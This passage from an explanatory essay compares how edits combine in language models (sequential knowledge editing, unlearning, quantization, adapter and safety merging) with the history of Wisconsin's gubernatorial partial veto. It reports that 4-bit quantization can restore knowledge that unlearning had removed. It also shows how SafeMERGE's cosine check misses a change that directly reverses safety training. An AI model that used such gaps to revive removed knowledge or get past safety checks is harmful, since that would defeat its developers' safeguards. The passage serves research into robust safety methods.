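Edits can be made in sequence and still give the result of solving for all of them together, as in the last row of the two-weight example. Liu and colleagues do this by keeping a running summary of all earlier keys and using it to compute each new change. They proved that the size of the edited weights then stays below a fixed limit, under assumptions that include bounded keys. The limit instead grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects earlier keys but does not fully match the joint solution.

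They tested this with 10,000 edits, made one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which restricts changes to directions that stored keys hardly use, failed after about 2,000. The new version of MEMIT lasted the full sequence. On Qwen3-8B, it produced these results:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
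| Keeps its answers to unrelated questions | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The joint solution does less damage with the same facts, so the collapse came from computing each change without properly allowing for the others, not from the facts themselves. The score for unrelated questions is low throughout, and without a score for the unedited model it is hard to tell how much of that the first 1,000 edits caused. On a different set of facts, that score stayed at about 38%. The match with the joint solution is exact only when edits to different layers do not affect one another.

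A second approach handled the largest number of edits. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a layer's input for each new fact and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. It rescales both using the average and spread of all such values so far, then solves for a small change to the weights. On Llama-3-8B, the edited model gave 85.7% of the new answers after 20,000 edits and 83.5% after two million. For reworded questions, the figures were 81.3% and 79.1%. In a shorter test, success fell from 84.5% to 1.1% without updates to the running averages.

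*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a method called StableEdit. After 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made 100 at a time, the model gave 72.4% of the new answers, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit. On another set of 20,000 facts, StableEdit reached 88.9%, AlphaEdit 4.5% and MEMIT 0.7%.

They also found that edits worked better when others had come before them, because the early edits improved the averages the method uses. With a suitable method, therefore, damage does not have to accumulate. When they removed the rescaling from StableEdit, a Mistral model scored 39.13% on the new facts, almost the same as the 39.14% it had scored before any editing. The edits had become too weak to have an effect, which is a different failure from MEMIT's collapse.

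It is less clear how far these numbers carry over to ordinary use. Because of the cost, Gu and colleagues had another model judge the answers on only one set of facts. They found general abilities almost unchanged after 20,000 edits but did not test them after two million. Ma and colleagues found similar results on five language tasks after up to 30,000 edits.

Other recent methods have been shown to work over far fewer edits. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) preserved scores on MMLU and school mathematics after 3,000 edits, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports good results on reworded facts after 5,000. On a harder test, a method can reach its limit after a few dozen edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models can use their new facts while following instructions. Its proposed method scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B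 after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

### Mixing different kinds of correction

A developer may want to correct facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge from it and compress it to run on cheaper hardware. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of such changes, mainly on Llama-3-8B, using three methods of knowledge editing, three of unlearning and four of compression. Two of the compression methods prune the model, setting some weights to zero, and two quantize it, storing its weights less precisely.

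They applied each pair of changes in both orders and called the difference between the two scores "order sensitivity". They also reported how far the better order fell short of a perfect score. From these figures one can work out the approximate share of factual edits that succeeded in each order:

| Factual edits made by | Combined with | Better order | Other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (LoRA) | Unlearning by gradient ascent | 100% | 0% |
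| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by gradient difference | 99% | 32% |
| MEMIT | Unlearning by gradient difference | 93% | 53% |
| MEMIT | Unlearning by RMU | 97% | 96% |
| MEMIT | Pruning by Wanda, 25% of weights | 95% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning | Quantization by GPTQ, 4-bit | 79% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning | Quantization by AWQ, 4-bit | 99% | 95% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, but it badly damages everything else. This damage probably explains the first row, because a fact added afterwards can survive while one added before is lost. Gradient difference also trains the model on material it should keep. RMU scrambles the model's internal numbers for dangerous subjects, and its results barely depended on the order of the edits.

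No single order was best for everything. Pruning usually did less harm to factual edits when it came before them. Among the quantization methods, GPTQ worked better after the edits and AWQ before them. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested unlearning with four-choice questions about biological and cyber weapons, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. The model scored 28% when unlearning by gradient difference came before pruning with SparseGPT, and about 50% when the order was reversed.

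The order of the edits matters because each method computes its change from the model it receives. If the changes were fixed lists of numbers, order could not matter, because θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> equals θ + Δ<sub>2</sub> + Δ<sub>1</sub>. A difference between the two orders is also evidence of interaction in at least one of them. The additive prediction is the same for both orders, since it uses only the scores for the base model and for each change alone, so two different results cannot both match it. Most of these interactions destroy something, as when unlearning overwrites a fact, rather than create a new behaviour.

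Most compressed models have to be decompressed before editing, so when compression came first, the researchers compressed the model again after the edit. That order therefore included two rounds of compression, which complicates the comparison.

General tests did not reliably reveal these problems. Changing the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed the success of the factual edits by 24 points but did not measurably change the MMLU score. The results for editing combined with compression differed between Llama and the two other models tested, while the results involving unlearning were more consistent.

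### How quantization can restore unlearned knowledge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a model by quantization can bring back knowledge that engineers had apparently removed. They used six unlearning methods to make models forget either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after quantization from 16 bits per weight to 4.

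One of the Harry Potter experiments has all four scores needed to calculate the interaction. The scores measure how closely the model reproduces the novels' text:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 |
| Original, quantized to 4 bits | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 |
| Unlearned, quantized to 4 bits | 75.6 |

Quantization alone lowers the score by 14.5 points and unlearning alone lowers it by 86.8, so if the effects simply added, the model with both changes would score −1.5, or effectively zero. It actually scores 75.6, an interaction of about 77 points. Neither change alone brings back any text, and a developer who tested the unlearned model only before compressing it would have missed the problem.

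The cause is rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the allowed values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning changed a weight from 3 to 9, both values become 0 and the correction disappears. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 9 remain different. In the same experiment, the unlearned model quantized to 8 bits scored 12.4, about the same as without quantization.

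Unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value as before. Quantization therefore cancels most of the unlearning edit, as in dilution, and the original behaviour returns. This is a large interaction by the formula, but the restored text was already in the original model.

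The problem does not affect every method. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined RMU with 4-bit quantization by AWQ, the model scored 27% to 28% on the weapons questions, close to guessing, whichever was applied first. That test used multiple-choice questions, which might miss knowledge a model can still write out.

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the experiment above, this reduced the quantized model's score from 75.6 to 16.4. However, the approach cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 when combined with another unlearning method.

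Later methods have reduced the problem with less obvious harm. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Barros and colleagues (2026) do the unlearning in adapters, which concentrates the change enough for it to survive rounding. With one unlearning method, this also raised the quantized model's score from 50.2 to 58.1 on material it was meant to keep. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to directions in which small changes to the weights undo the forgetting, and it proposes training that avoids them.

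*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model treated with its method scored 0.9 for reproducing the novels after 4-bit quantization, while the quantized original model scored 94.0. Quantization raised the treated model's score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a quantized model that had never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit quantization made the model somewhat less useful.

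## Did Wisconsin's limits on the veto work?

Wisconsin's courts and voters have limited the partial veto several times since 1935. Judges set conditions for the text that remains after a veto. Voters banned one way of cutting in 1990 and another in 2008, and in November 2026 they banned one kind of result. The first two bans stopped the practices they described, but governors kept rewriting bills with cuts that were still legal.

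### What the courts require

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025) lists the conditions the court had set over ninety years. A governor may strike text only from a bill that appropriates money. The remaining text must be a "complete, entire, and workable law" and must not be wholly new or unrelated to the original bill. Within those limits, the governor may strike words, letters or numbers, except in the ways voters have since banned.

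The requirement of a workable law dates from the 1935 case on emergency relief, and it is easy to meet. Judges ask only whether the remaining text can operate as a law, however far it departs from what the legislature wanted. In the invented two-sentence bill, "The department shall fund schools" would meet the requirement, because it requires a named body to do a definite thing.

*Kleczka v. Conta* (1978) concerned a bill that let taxpayers add a dollar to their own tax bills for a campaign fund. After the governor's veto, the dollar came out of the state's general fund instead. The court upheld the veto on the ground that the legislature could have passed the same law itself. But a legislature can pass almost anything, so this reasoning allows nearly any text that a governor can produce by veto.

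The condition about unrelated laws came in 1988, when the legislature challenged dozens of Governor Tommy Thompson's vetoes and lost. The court held that a new law had to be germane to the subject of the provisions the governor had struck. In 2025 it described the test as comparing the new law with the original bill. The two comparisons can lead to different results because a state budget covers most of what a state government does. A sentence about schools is related to the budget even if the governor made it out of provisions about roads.

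The rule about appropriations dates from 1936. It fully protects ordinary bills but does not protect policies that legislators put in a budget at all, because a single appropriation exposes the whole bill to the partial veto.

### Two bans on ways of cutting

Some of Thompson's vetoes in the 1988 case removed individual letters to form new words, a practice that Champagne and colleagues trace to his predecessor, Anthony Earl. People called it the Vanna White veto, after the game show presenter who reveals letters. A governor could, for example, strike six letters from "detention" to leave "ten".

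Voters banned this in April 1990, and a governor now "may not create a new word by rejecting individual letters." The ban did not make governors use the veto less overall. Thompson made 457 partial vetoes in the 1991 budget, which was still the record when Champagne and colleagues wrote in 2019. That figure includes every kind of partial veto, even the deletion of a single item, so it does not show how often he rewrote the legislature's policies.

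Thompson also crossed out an appropriation of $350,000 and wrote in $250,000, which he could not have made by deleting digits because the original contains no 2. The court allowed this in 1995 because $250,000 is part of $350,000. A figure that a governor writes in must therefore be smaller than the one it replaces, but the court set no such rule for figures made by deletion. In 1997 it refused to extend the write-in power to anything except appropriation amounts.

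The 2008 amendment was a response to vetoes like the one Doyle used to transfer $427 million. Voters approved it by 575,582 to 239,613, with about 71% in favor. A governor may no longer "create a new sentence by combining parts of 2 or more sentences" of the bill, but Champagne and colleagues note that a governor may still strike whole sentences or parts of a single sentence.

Whether the ban applies therefore depends on where the drafters put their full stops. As two sentences, the invented bill is now safe from the veto that made "The department shall fund schools". Suppose the drafters had joined its sentences with a comma and "and":

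> The department shall ~~repair bridges, and the board may study whether to~~ fund schools.

The remaining law has the same words, but they now all come from one sentence, so the 2008 amendment does not forbid the veto. Budget bills are full of long sentences with many clauses.

The amendment also did nothing about digits. In 2017 Governor Scott Walker received a budget with a one-year moratorium affecting school energy efficiency projects, which was to end after "December 31, 2018". He struck the second digit of the day, the comma and the first digit of the year:

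> December 3~~1, 2~~018

The moratorium now ran until December 3018. Walker had not made a word out of letters or joined two sentences, so neither ban applied. Opponents challenged the veto, but in 2020 the court dismissed their case because they had waited too long to bring it.

### Three vetoes struck down without a rule

On the same day in July 2020, the court decided *Bartlett v. Evers*, in which taxpayers challenged four sets of vetoes that Governor Tony Evers had made in the 2019 budget. Evers lost on three of them:

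| Subject | Effect of the veto | Justices against, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | A fund for replacing buses became one for alternative fuels | 5 |
| Local roads | A fund for road improvements became one for local grants | 5 |
| Vaping products | The taxed products now included the liquid | 4 |
| Truck registration | The fees changed | 2 |

The justices disagreed about why. Two would have upheld all four sets under the existing tests, while two others would have struck down all four because the legislature had never passed the resulting laws. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack asked whether a veto had changed the subject of the provision, and rejected the vetoes on buses and roads because they had.

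Justice Brian Hagedorn, joined by Justice Annette Ziegler, proposed a different rule, under which a governor may remove a policy the legislature proposed but may not edit the text to create one it did not propose. In the invented bill, the governor could strike the whole sentence about the board's study, because that would only remove a policy. The governor could not turn permission to study school funding into a duty to fund schools, however the drafters had punctuated the sentence. Hagedorn's rule would have been the broadest limit yet on rewriting, but it would have required judges to decide in each case whether a policy was new.

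None of these approaches won four votes, so *Bartlett* set no precedent, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court later noted. The court struck down three of Evers's vetoes but gave him no rule for which vetoes to avoid in the next budget.

### The 402-year veto

In 2023 Evers proposed raising the state's limit on how much revenue school districts may collect per pupil. The increase was to be $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases tied to inflation. The legislature cut this to $325 in each of the two years and dropped the link to inflation. The bill that came back to Evers applied the increase to "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". He struck digits, words and a hyphen:

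> 2023–~~24 school year and the 20~~24~~–~~25

This left "2023–2425", so the increase would apply for 402 years instead of two. If no later legislature changes the law, the yearly increases will add up to $130,650 per pupil. Evers said he wanted to give schools predictable increases for the foreseeable future. The veto also brought back, in a different form, the lasting increase that he had asked for and the legislature had refused. The senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to hold a vote.

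Two taxpayers sued. They accepted that the veto met all the court's existing tests but made two new arguments. One was that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years, just as $350,000 could not be part of $250,000. The other was that the 1990 ban on making words from letters should also cover making numbers from digits.

The court upheld the veto in April 2025 by four votes to three. Justice Jill Karofsky wrote for the majority that the 1990 amendment mentions only words and letters, and that "10", unlike "ten", is not a word made of letters. The history supports this reading. Governor Lucey had struck a digit from a sum of money as early as 1973, and the court had discussed digits separately from letters in 1988, so the drafters of the 1990 ban had good reason to know that digits were a separate issue.

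The argument about "part" was harder to answer. Karofsky replied that the court had required a smaller number only for figures that governors write in, and only for appropriations. This describes the earlier cases accurately, but it does not explain why "part" should require a smaller number when a governor writes in a figure, yet allow one 200 times larger when the governor deletes text. Only three justices joined this section of the opinion. McCarthy (2025) points out in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, a briefing for legislators, that the court has no majority rationale for rejecting the argument.

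Hagedorn wrote the dissent, joined by Ziegler and Justice Rebecca Bradley. They objected that a governor could now cross out any of the letters, numbers and punctuation in a bill to make a law the legislature had never considered. The majority acknowledged that a 400-year change was "significant and attention-grabbing" but found nothing in the constitution that limits how much a veto may change policy.

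The change since *Bartlett* was due in large part to the court's membership. All three dissenters had voted in 2020 against at least three of Evers's four vetoes. Two justices in the new majority had voted to uphold all four, and the other two had joined the court since then.

### The governors' defence and the court's advice

Governors have long defended the power by pointing to how legislatures write budgets. In 1913, according to Champagne and colleagues, Governor McGovern complained that legislators had put four-fifths of nearly $25 million in spending into "blanket bills", some with as many as 100 items. The bills had also reached him too late for legislators to pass replacements for any he rejected. He wanted either the power to veto single items or a separate bill for each. His successor, Emanuel Philipp, asked the legislature for separate bills in 1915.

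This is a good argument for letting governors remove things, but a much weaker one for vetoes that create something, such as Walker's thousand-year moratorium. Defenders of those vetoes rely on the constitution, which the court reads as giving the governor a "quasi-legislative" role. They can also argue that the legislature has the last word, since it can override a veto or change the law in its next budget. In practice, overrides almost never succeed, and a new budget goes back to the same governor for signature.

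The Wisconsin Supreme Court ended its 2025 opinion by listing options for legislators. They could change the school provision in a later budget, propose a constitutional amendment, or write budget bills with the veto in mind. They could also put policy in bills separate from appropriations, where the partial veto does not apply. McGovern had asked for something similar to this last option in 1913.

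Two months later, in *Legislature v. DPI*, the court made separation easier. The legislature had set aside $50 million for literacy in the 2023 budget and created the literacy programme in another act that contained no money. A third bill set up two accounts to spend the funds, one for the state's literacy office and its coaches and one to help schools comply with the new act. The bill listed the amount appropriated as $0. Evers used partial vetoes to merge the two accounts into one with a broader purpose.

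All seven justices ruled that he had no power to do so. A bill counts as an appropriation bill only if it sets aside public money in its own text, and this one expressly set aside none. The law therefore took effect as the legislature wrote it. McCarthy concludes that legislators can protect a new programme from the partial veto by funding it in a different bill, even if the programme cannot run without that money.

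However, when legislators put a policy in a separate bill, they lose the leverage of attaching it to a budget that the state needs, and the governor can still veto the whole bill. Separation can also leave a programme without its funding. In the same case, the education department complained that a legislative committee was withholding the literacy funds, and the court found it could not grant the remedy the department wanted.

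### The amendment of 2026

Republican legislators chose instead to pursue a constitutional amendment, which does not require the governor's signature. The new text, as given in Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Prohibit Partial Veto to Increase Tax or Fee Amendment (2026)*, keeps the 1990 and 2008 bans and adds that a governor may not use the partial veto to create or raise a tax or fee, or to "authorize the creation or increase" of one.

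An amendment has to pass two successive legislatures before it goes to voters. This one passed in 2024 by 64 to 34 in the assembly and 22 to 10 in the senate, with no Democratic votes. The next legislature passed it by smaller margins, 54 to 41 in the assembly and 18 to 15 in the senate, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin voters to decide on a constitutional amendment* (2026). Opponents compared the amendment to earlier Republican efforts to take power away from Evers after his election.

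Voters narrowly approved the amendment on 3 November 2026. Redman (2026), in *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*, reported 51% in favour, and Goldstein (2026), in *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here's what that means*, also reported that it had passed. But the local radio station WVBO, in *2/3 State Referendums fail on the November 3 Wisconsin ballot* (2026), reported that it had failed by 1,302,896 votes to 1,266,838, with 98% of the vote counted. The station, or the television report it relayed, probably swapped the yes and no votes. If the larger number was the yes vote, the amendment won 50.7%, which rounds to Redman's figure.

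The certified vote totals would settle the matter, but they are hard to find. Focal News' *Wisconsin Elections Commission to Certify Nov. 3 Results, Ushering in Democratic Trifecta* (2026) listed the amendment's approval among the results due for certification on 30 November. The outlet's later article, *Wisconsin Certifies Election Results, Ushering in Democratic Trifecta* (2026), reported that the commission had certified the election but had not included vote totals in its announcement. The later article also wrongly states that Evers won re-election, so it is weak evidence for any detail.

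Unlike the earlier bans, the amendment applies however the governor makes the cut. The governor may not strike a digit, a word or half a sentence if the result is a new or higher tax. The word "authorize" is important because a higher revenue limit does not itself raise anyone's taxes, but it lets school districts collect more, partly from property taxes. A ban on tax increases alone might have missed the 402-year veto, which prompted the amendment.

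The amendment's meaning is still partly unclear. Suppose a tax is $100, the legislature passes a budget that cuts it to $80, and the governor strikes the cut. The tax stays at $100, which is $20 more than in the bill but no more than before. Courts may have to decide whether that counts as an increase. The amendment restricts how governors approve bills from now on, and nothing in its text repeals the 402-year increase. David Crowley, the Democrat who takes office in January 2027, will be the first governor to receive a budget under the new rule, so nobody yet knows how governors will respond.

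Legislators have also considered a stricter rule that would let a governor only strike entire sections of a bill or reduce appropriations. The court said this rule would largely replace its earlier veto decisions. The earliest possible vote was in April 2027, but Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Limit Governor's Partial Veto Power to Entire Bill Sections Amendment (2027)* lists the proposal as not on the ballot.

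### Four kinds of limit

Wisconsin's rules restrict four different things: the material that a governor may cut, the form of the cutting, the text that remains, and the effect of the new law. One way to compare them is to apply each rule to the three best-known vetoes, whether or not the rule existed at the time:

| Rule | What it limits | Doyle's $427 million transfer | Walker's 1,000 years | Evers's 402 years |
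|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only appropriation bills, with policy kept in other bills | Material | Probably stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| No new words from struck letters (1990) | Form of cutting | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| No new sentence from parts of several (2008) | Form of cutting | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it |
| A complete and workable law (1935) | What remains | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
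| Related to the original bill (1988) | What remains | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Allows it |
| No new or higher tax or fee (2026) | Effect | Allows it | Allows it | Probably stops it |

The limit on material does best, but only on the condition in the first row. In practice it stopped none of these vetoes, because legislators had put all three sets of provisions in a budget. The limit depends on the legislature keeping provisions out of the budget before the bill reaches the governor.

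Rules about form are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can compare the marked-up bill with the final law and see whether the governor joined two sentences. They are also the easiest to get around, because a governor can often reach the same result with a different cut. The tests of the remaining text apply to every kind of cut, but the courts made them so easy to meet that all three vetoes would probably pass.

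A limit on effects applies to any method of cutting, including methods no governor has thought of yet. But drafters have to name the effect in advance, and the drafters of the 2026 rule named the one that had just angered them. Under that rule, a governor could still use a veto to extend a moratorium by a thousand years, as long as the veto did not raise a tax or fee or authorise anyone else to raise one.

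## Can rules or tests prevent unintended combinations in neural networks?

Engineers have tried to limit how edits are combined, much as Wisconsin limited the veto. Some rules restrict the form of an edit, and others keep certain weights out of a merge. These rules can greatly reduce damage, but they always guarantee something narrower than good behaviour. Testing how the finished model behaves comes closer to ensuring this, but it reveals only the problems that someone thought to look for.

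### Perpendicular adapters

The best-known rule about the form of edits is orthogonality, which means making edits perpendicular so that they don't interfere with each other. The result depends on which lists of numbers the engineer makes perpendicular.

Suppose a layer receives the numbers (3, 2) whenever the model works on task 1, and the adapter for task 1 has A<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0). An engineer is choosing A<sub>2</sub> for a second adapter that should leave task 1 alone:

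| A<sub>2</sub> | Perpendicular to A<sub>1</sub>? | What A<sub>2</sub> takes from task 1's input |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Yes | 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| (2, −3) | No | 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0 |

To protect a task, an adapter has to be perpendicular to that task's data. With (0, 1), the two adapters are perpendicular to each other, but the second still produces a 2 from task 1's input, which B<sub>2</sub> turns into a change to the output. With (2, −3), the second adapter has no effect on task 1, even though the adapters are not perpendicular.

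Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, turned this into a training method called OSRM. Before training the second adapter, they run examples from task 1 through the model and record the inputs to each layer. Ideally, A<sub>2</sub> would map all these inputs to 0, but real inputs have at least a small component in every direction, so they start A<sub>2</sub> in the directions where those components are smallest. Keeping A<sub>2</sub> fixed there made the adapter noticeably worse at its own task, so they let training change it, and it moved by about 14% at most.

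Merging adapters for eight language tasks on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with task arithmetic gave an average score of 70.0 for ordinary adapters and 76.6 for OSRM adapters. Used separately, the OSRM adapters averaged 87.9, so merging still lowered the average by about 11 points. On another model, T5-large, OSRM raised the merged average only from 53.0 to 55.8, and the score for recognising paraphrases fell from 44.9 to 28.9. OSRM also needs data from the other tasks before training begins, so it can't repair adapters that are already trained.

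*LoRI* (2025) uses a method that needs less computation. It fixes each adapter's A as a random matrix, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The paper reports less interference from adding the adapters' products than from adding their factors. This is expected, since adding factors creates cross products whatever the angle between the A matrices.

The meanings of two adapters may mix even when their outputs are strictly orthogonal (perpendicular). In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each for one concept, and merged them in all 435 pairs. For each number in a layer's output, they randomly picked one of the two adapters to contribute, at double strength. Suppose the adapters would have added (4, 2, 6, 2) and (1, 3, 5, 7). If the first adapter is picked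 for places 1 and 3, and the second for places 2 and 4, the contributions become (8, 0, 12, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 14), which are orthogonal whatever the original numbers were.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues dropped half of each adapter's contributions independently, so that the two could overlap. Five people then judged which images better showed both concepts. They chose the orthogonal version 52.7% of the time and the overlapping version 47.3%, too small a difference to count as a benefit. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of comparisons and to the overlapping version in 84.0%.

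The researchers suggest that interference between adapters can improve images. Their data support this only weakly, because dropping contributions also made images worse when overlap was allowed. They have stronger evidence that making the adapters perpendicular brought no visible gain.

This is a reason to be cautious about using orthogonality as a remedy elsewhere. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging adapters can reactivate latent reasoning traces in the model. It attributes this to conflicts in the final layers and calls for merging methods that account for orthogonality.

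### Editing in the null space

AlphaEdit applies a similar geometric rule to knowledge edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, require every change to be perpendicular to the keys of the facts that a model should keep. If K<sub>0</sub> is a grid of those keys and ΔK<sub>0</sub> = 0, then

> (W + Δ)K<sub>0</sub> = WK<sub>0</sub>

and every stored value stays the same, however large Δ is. The changes that meet this condition make up the null space of K<sub>0</sub>. To stay inside it, the researchers follow three steps:

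1. Collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia.
2. Find the directions that these keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K<sub>0</sub>K<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> with eigenvalues below 0.01.
3. Build a matrix P that erases the part of a change lying in any other direction, and apply ΔP instead of Δ.

They then choose Δ to

> minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>1</sub>‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK<sub>p</sub>‖²

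The first term fits the new facts, which have keys K<sub>1</sub> and values V<sub>1</sub>. The second keeps the change small, and the third preserves the facts stored by earlier edits, which have keys K<sub>p</sub>.

Suppose a layer has the weights (3, 0), and every fact to be preserved has the key (1, 0), which gives 3. A new fact has the key (1, 2) and should give 7. The smallest change that achieves this is (0.8, 1.6), but it raises the stored value from 3 to 3.8. AlphaEdit allows changes only to the second weight. A change of (0, 2) produces 7 for the new fact and leaves the stored value at 3.

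Suppose another new fact has the key (1, 1) and should give 10. The second weight would have to be 7, and the previous new fact would then give 17 instead of 7. The rule protects the old facts by restricting all the new ones to the remaining directions, where they can interfere with each other. A real layer has thousands of directions, but the number is still limited.

Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits with their method, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score for leaving closely related facts unchanged fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate even for those because of the 0.01 cut-off.

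Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, made 100 at a time. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to between 48% and 49%. The test only compares the probabilities of two answers, so guessing would score about the same. At 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B rose back to 69.4% and GPT-J to 97.8%, but the researchers could not tell whether the recovery was genuine. Liu and colleagues had seen AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, so the limit may depend on how engineers group the edits.

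Heavy editing also damaged abilities it was not meant to change. On Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The single score does not show whether the model refused too little, refused too much or stopped making sense.

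After only 2,000 edits, models that had excellent scores on the new facts wrote incoherently when asked to continue a text. A fault in the text-generation code was partly responsible, but replacing that code did not fix the edited models. A developer who compared only the probabilities of answers would have missed the problem.

The method also failed on two of five newer models. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but 45.3% on Gemma-2 and 48.9% on Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales a layer's output before passing it on, which may break the assumption that a change to the weights adds directly to what later layers receive. Phi-3 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in this test even before editing, so the problem may have been the test.

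### Protecting the parts tied to safety

A rule on material is meant to protect the parts of a model that matter most for safety. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use one to repair chat models whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning. They train a separate adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then mix it into the task adapter only in layers where the task adapter seems to have departed from the model's safety training.

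To decide which layers these are, they subtract the weights of the text-predicting model from those of the chat model built on it. The difference, V, stands for safety training. They project the task adapter's change ΔW onto V and calculate the cosine between the change and its projection:

> ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VV<sup>T</sup>/‖V‖

If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the layer gets a weighted average of its own adapter and the safe adapter. Suppose V is the column (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. A change of (4, 3) has the projection (4, 0) and a cosine of 0.8, so the layer stays as it is. A change of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so the layer gets the weighted average.

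The formula does not distinguish a change along V from one in the opposite direction. A change of (−4, 0) would directly reverse the safety training, but its projection is also (−4, 0), so the cosine between the two is 1 and the layer passes. Djuhera and colleagues describe the threshold as catching changes opposed to safety, but it does not catch this one.

The method worked well in their experiments all the same. They fine-tuned four chat models on school mathematics and measured how often each gave harmful answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests:

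| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, SafeMERGE | Maths score, fine-tuned | Maths score, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Mathematical ability barely declined. However, just adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced harmful answers to between 7.5% and 13.7%, so much of the benefit may come from the extra safety data rather than the choice of layers. The researchers tested direct requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Each merge also contained only one task adapter, so the results don't show what happens when several are combined.

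*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several specialised models and selects individual weights instead of layers. It scores each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss on a set of examples, which estimates how much the model relies on that weight. For each edit, it keeps only the changes to weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If the same weight is selected for several edits, none of them may change it, whereas TIES would keep the changes from one side.

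On Mistral-7B, this last step made an enormous difference:

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.75% | 50.19% |
| Mathematics model | 46.00% | 75.36% |
| Merged, contested weights included | 63.00% | 72.93% |
| Merged, contested weights left out | 16.00% | 50.34% |

The full method produced a much safer model, but it was hardly better at mathematics than the chat model alone. When Ma and colleagues merged chat, mathematics and code versions of Llama-3-8B, the merged model scored 52.4% on school mathematics, compared with 81.1% for the chat model and 79.0% for the mathematics model. In their abstract, they give this 52.4% as an example of the method preserving 95% of performance, but it is only about 66% of the mathematics model's score.

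Some of the apparent safety may also come from lost ability. The paper warns that a merged model can look safe because it no longer follows instructions, and leaves out the safety scores of the worst such cases.

The trade-off plausibly arises from shared weights. The researchers found substantial overlap between the top 20% of weights for safety and the top 20% for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers. Wisconsin's legislators can move a policy into a separate bill, but these models have no separate set of weights for refusals, so protecting refusals weakens the other skills somewhat.

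### Testing the combined model

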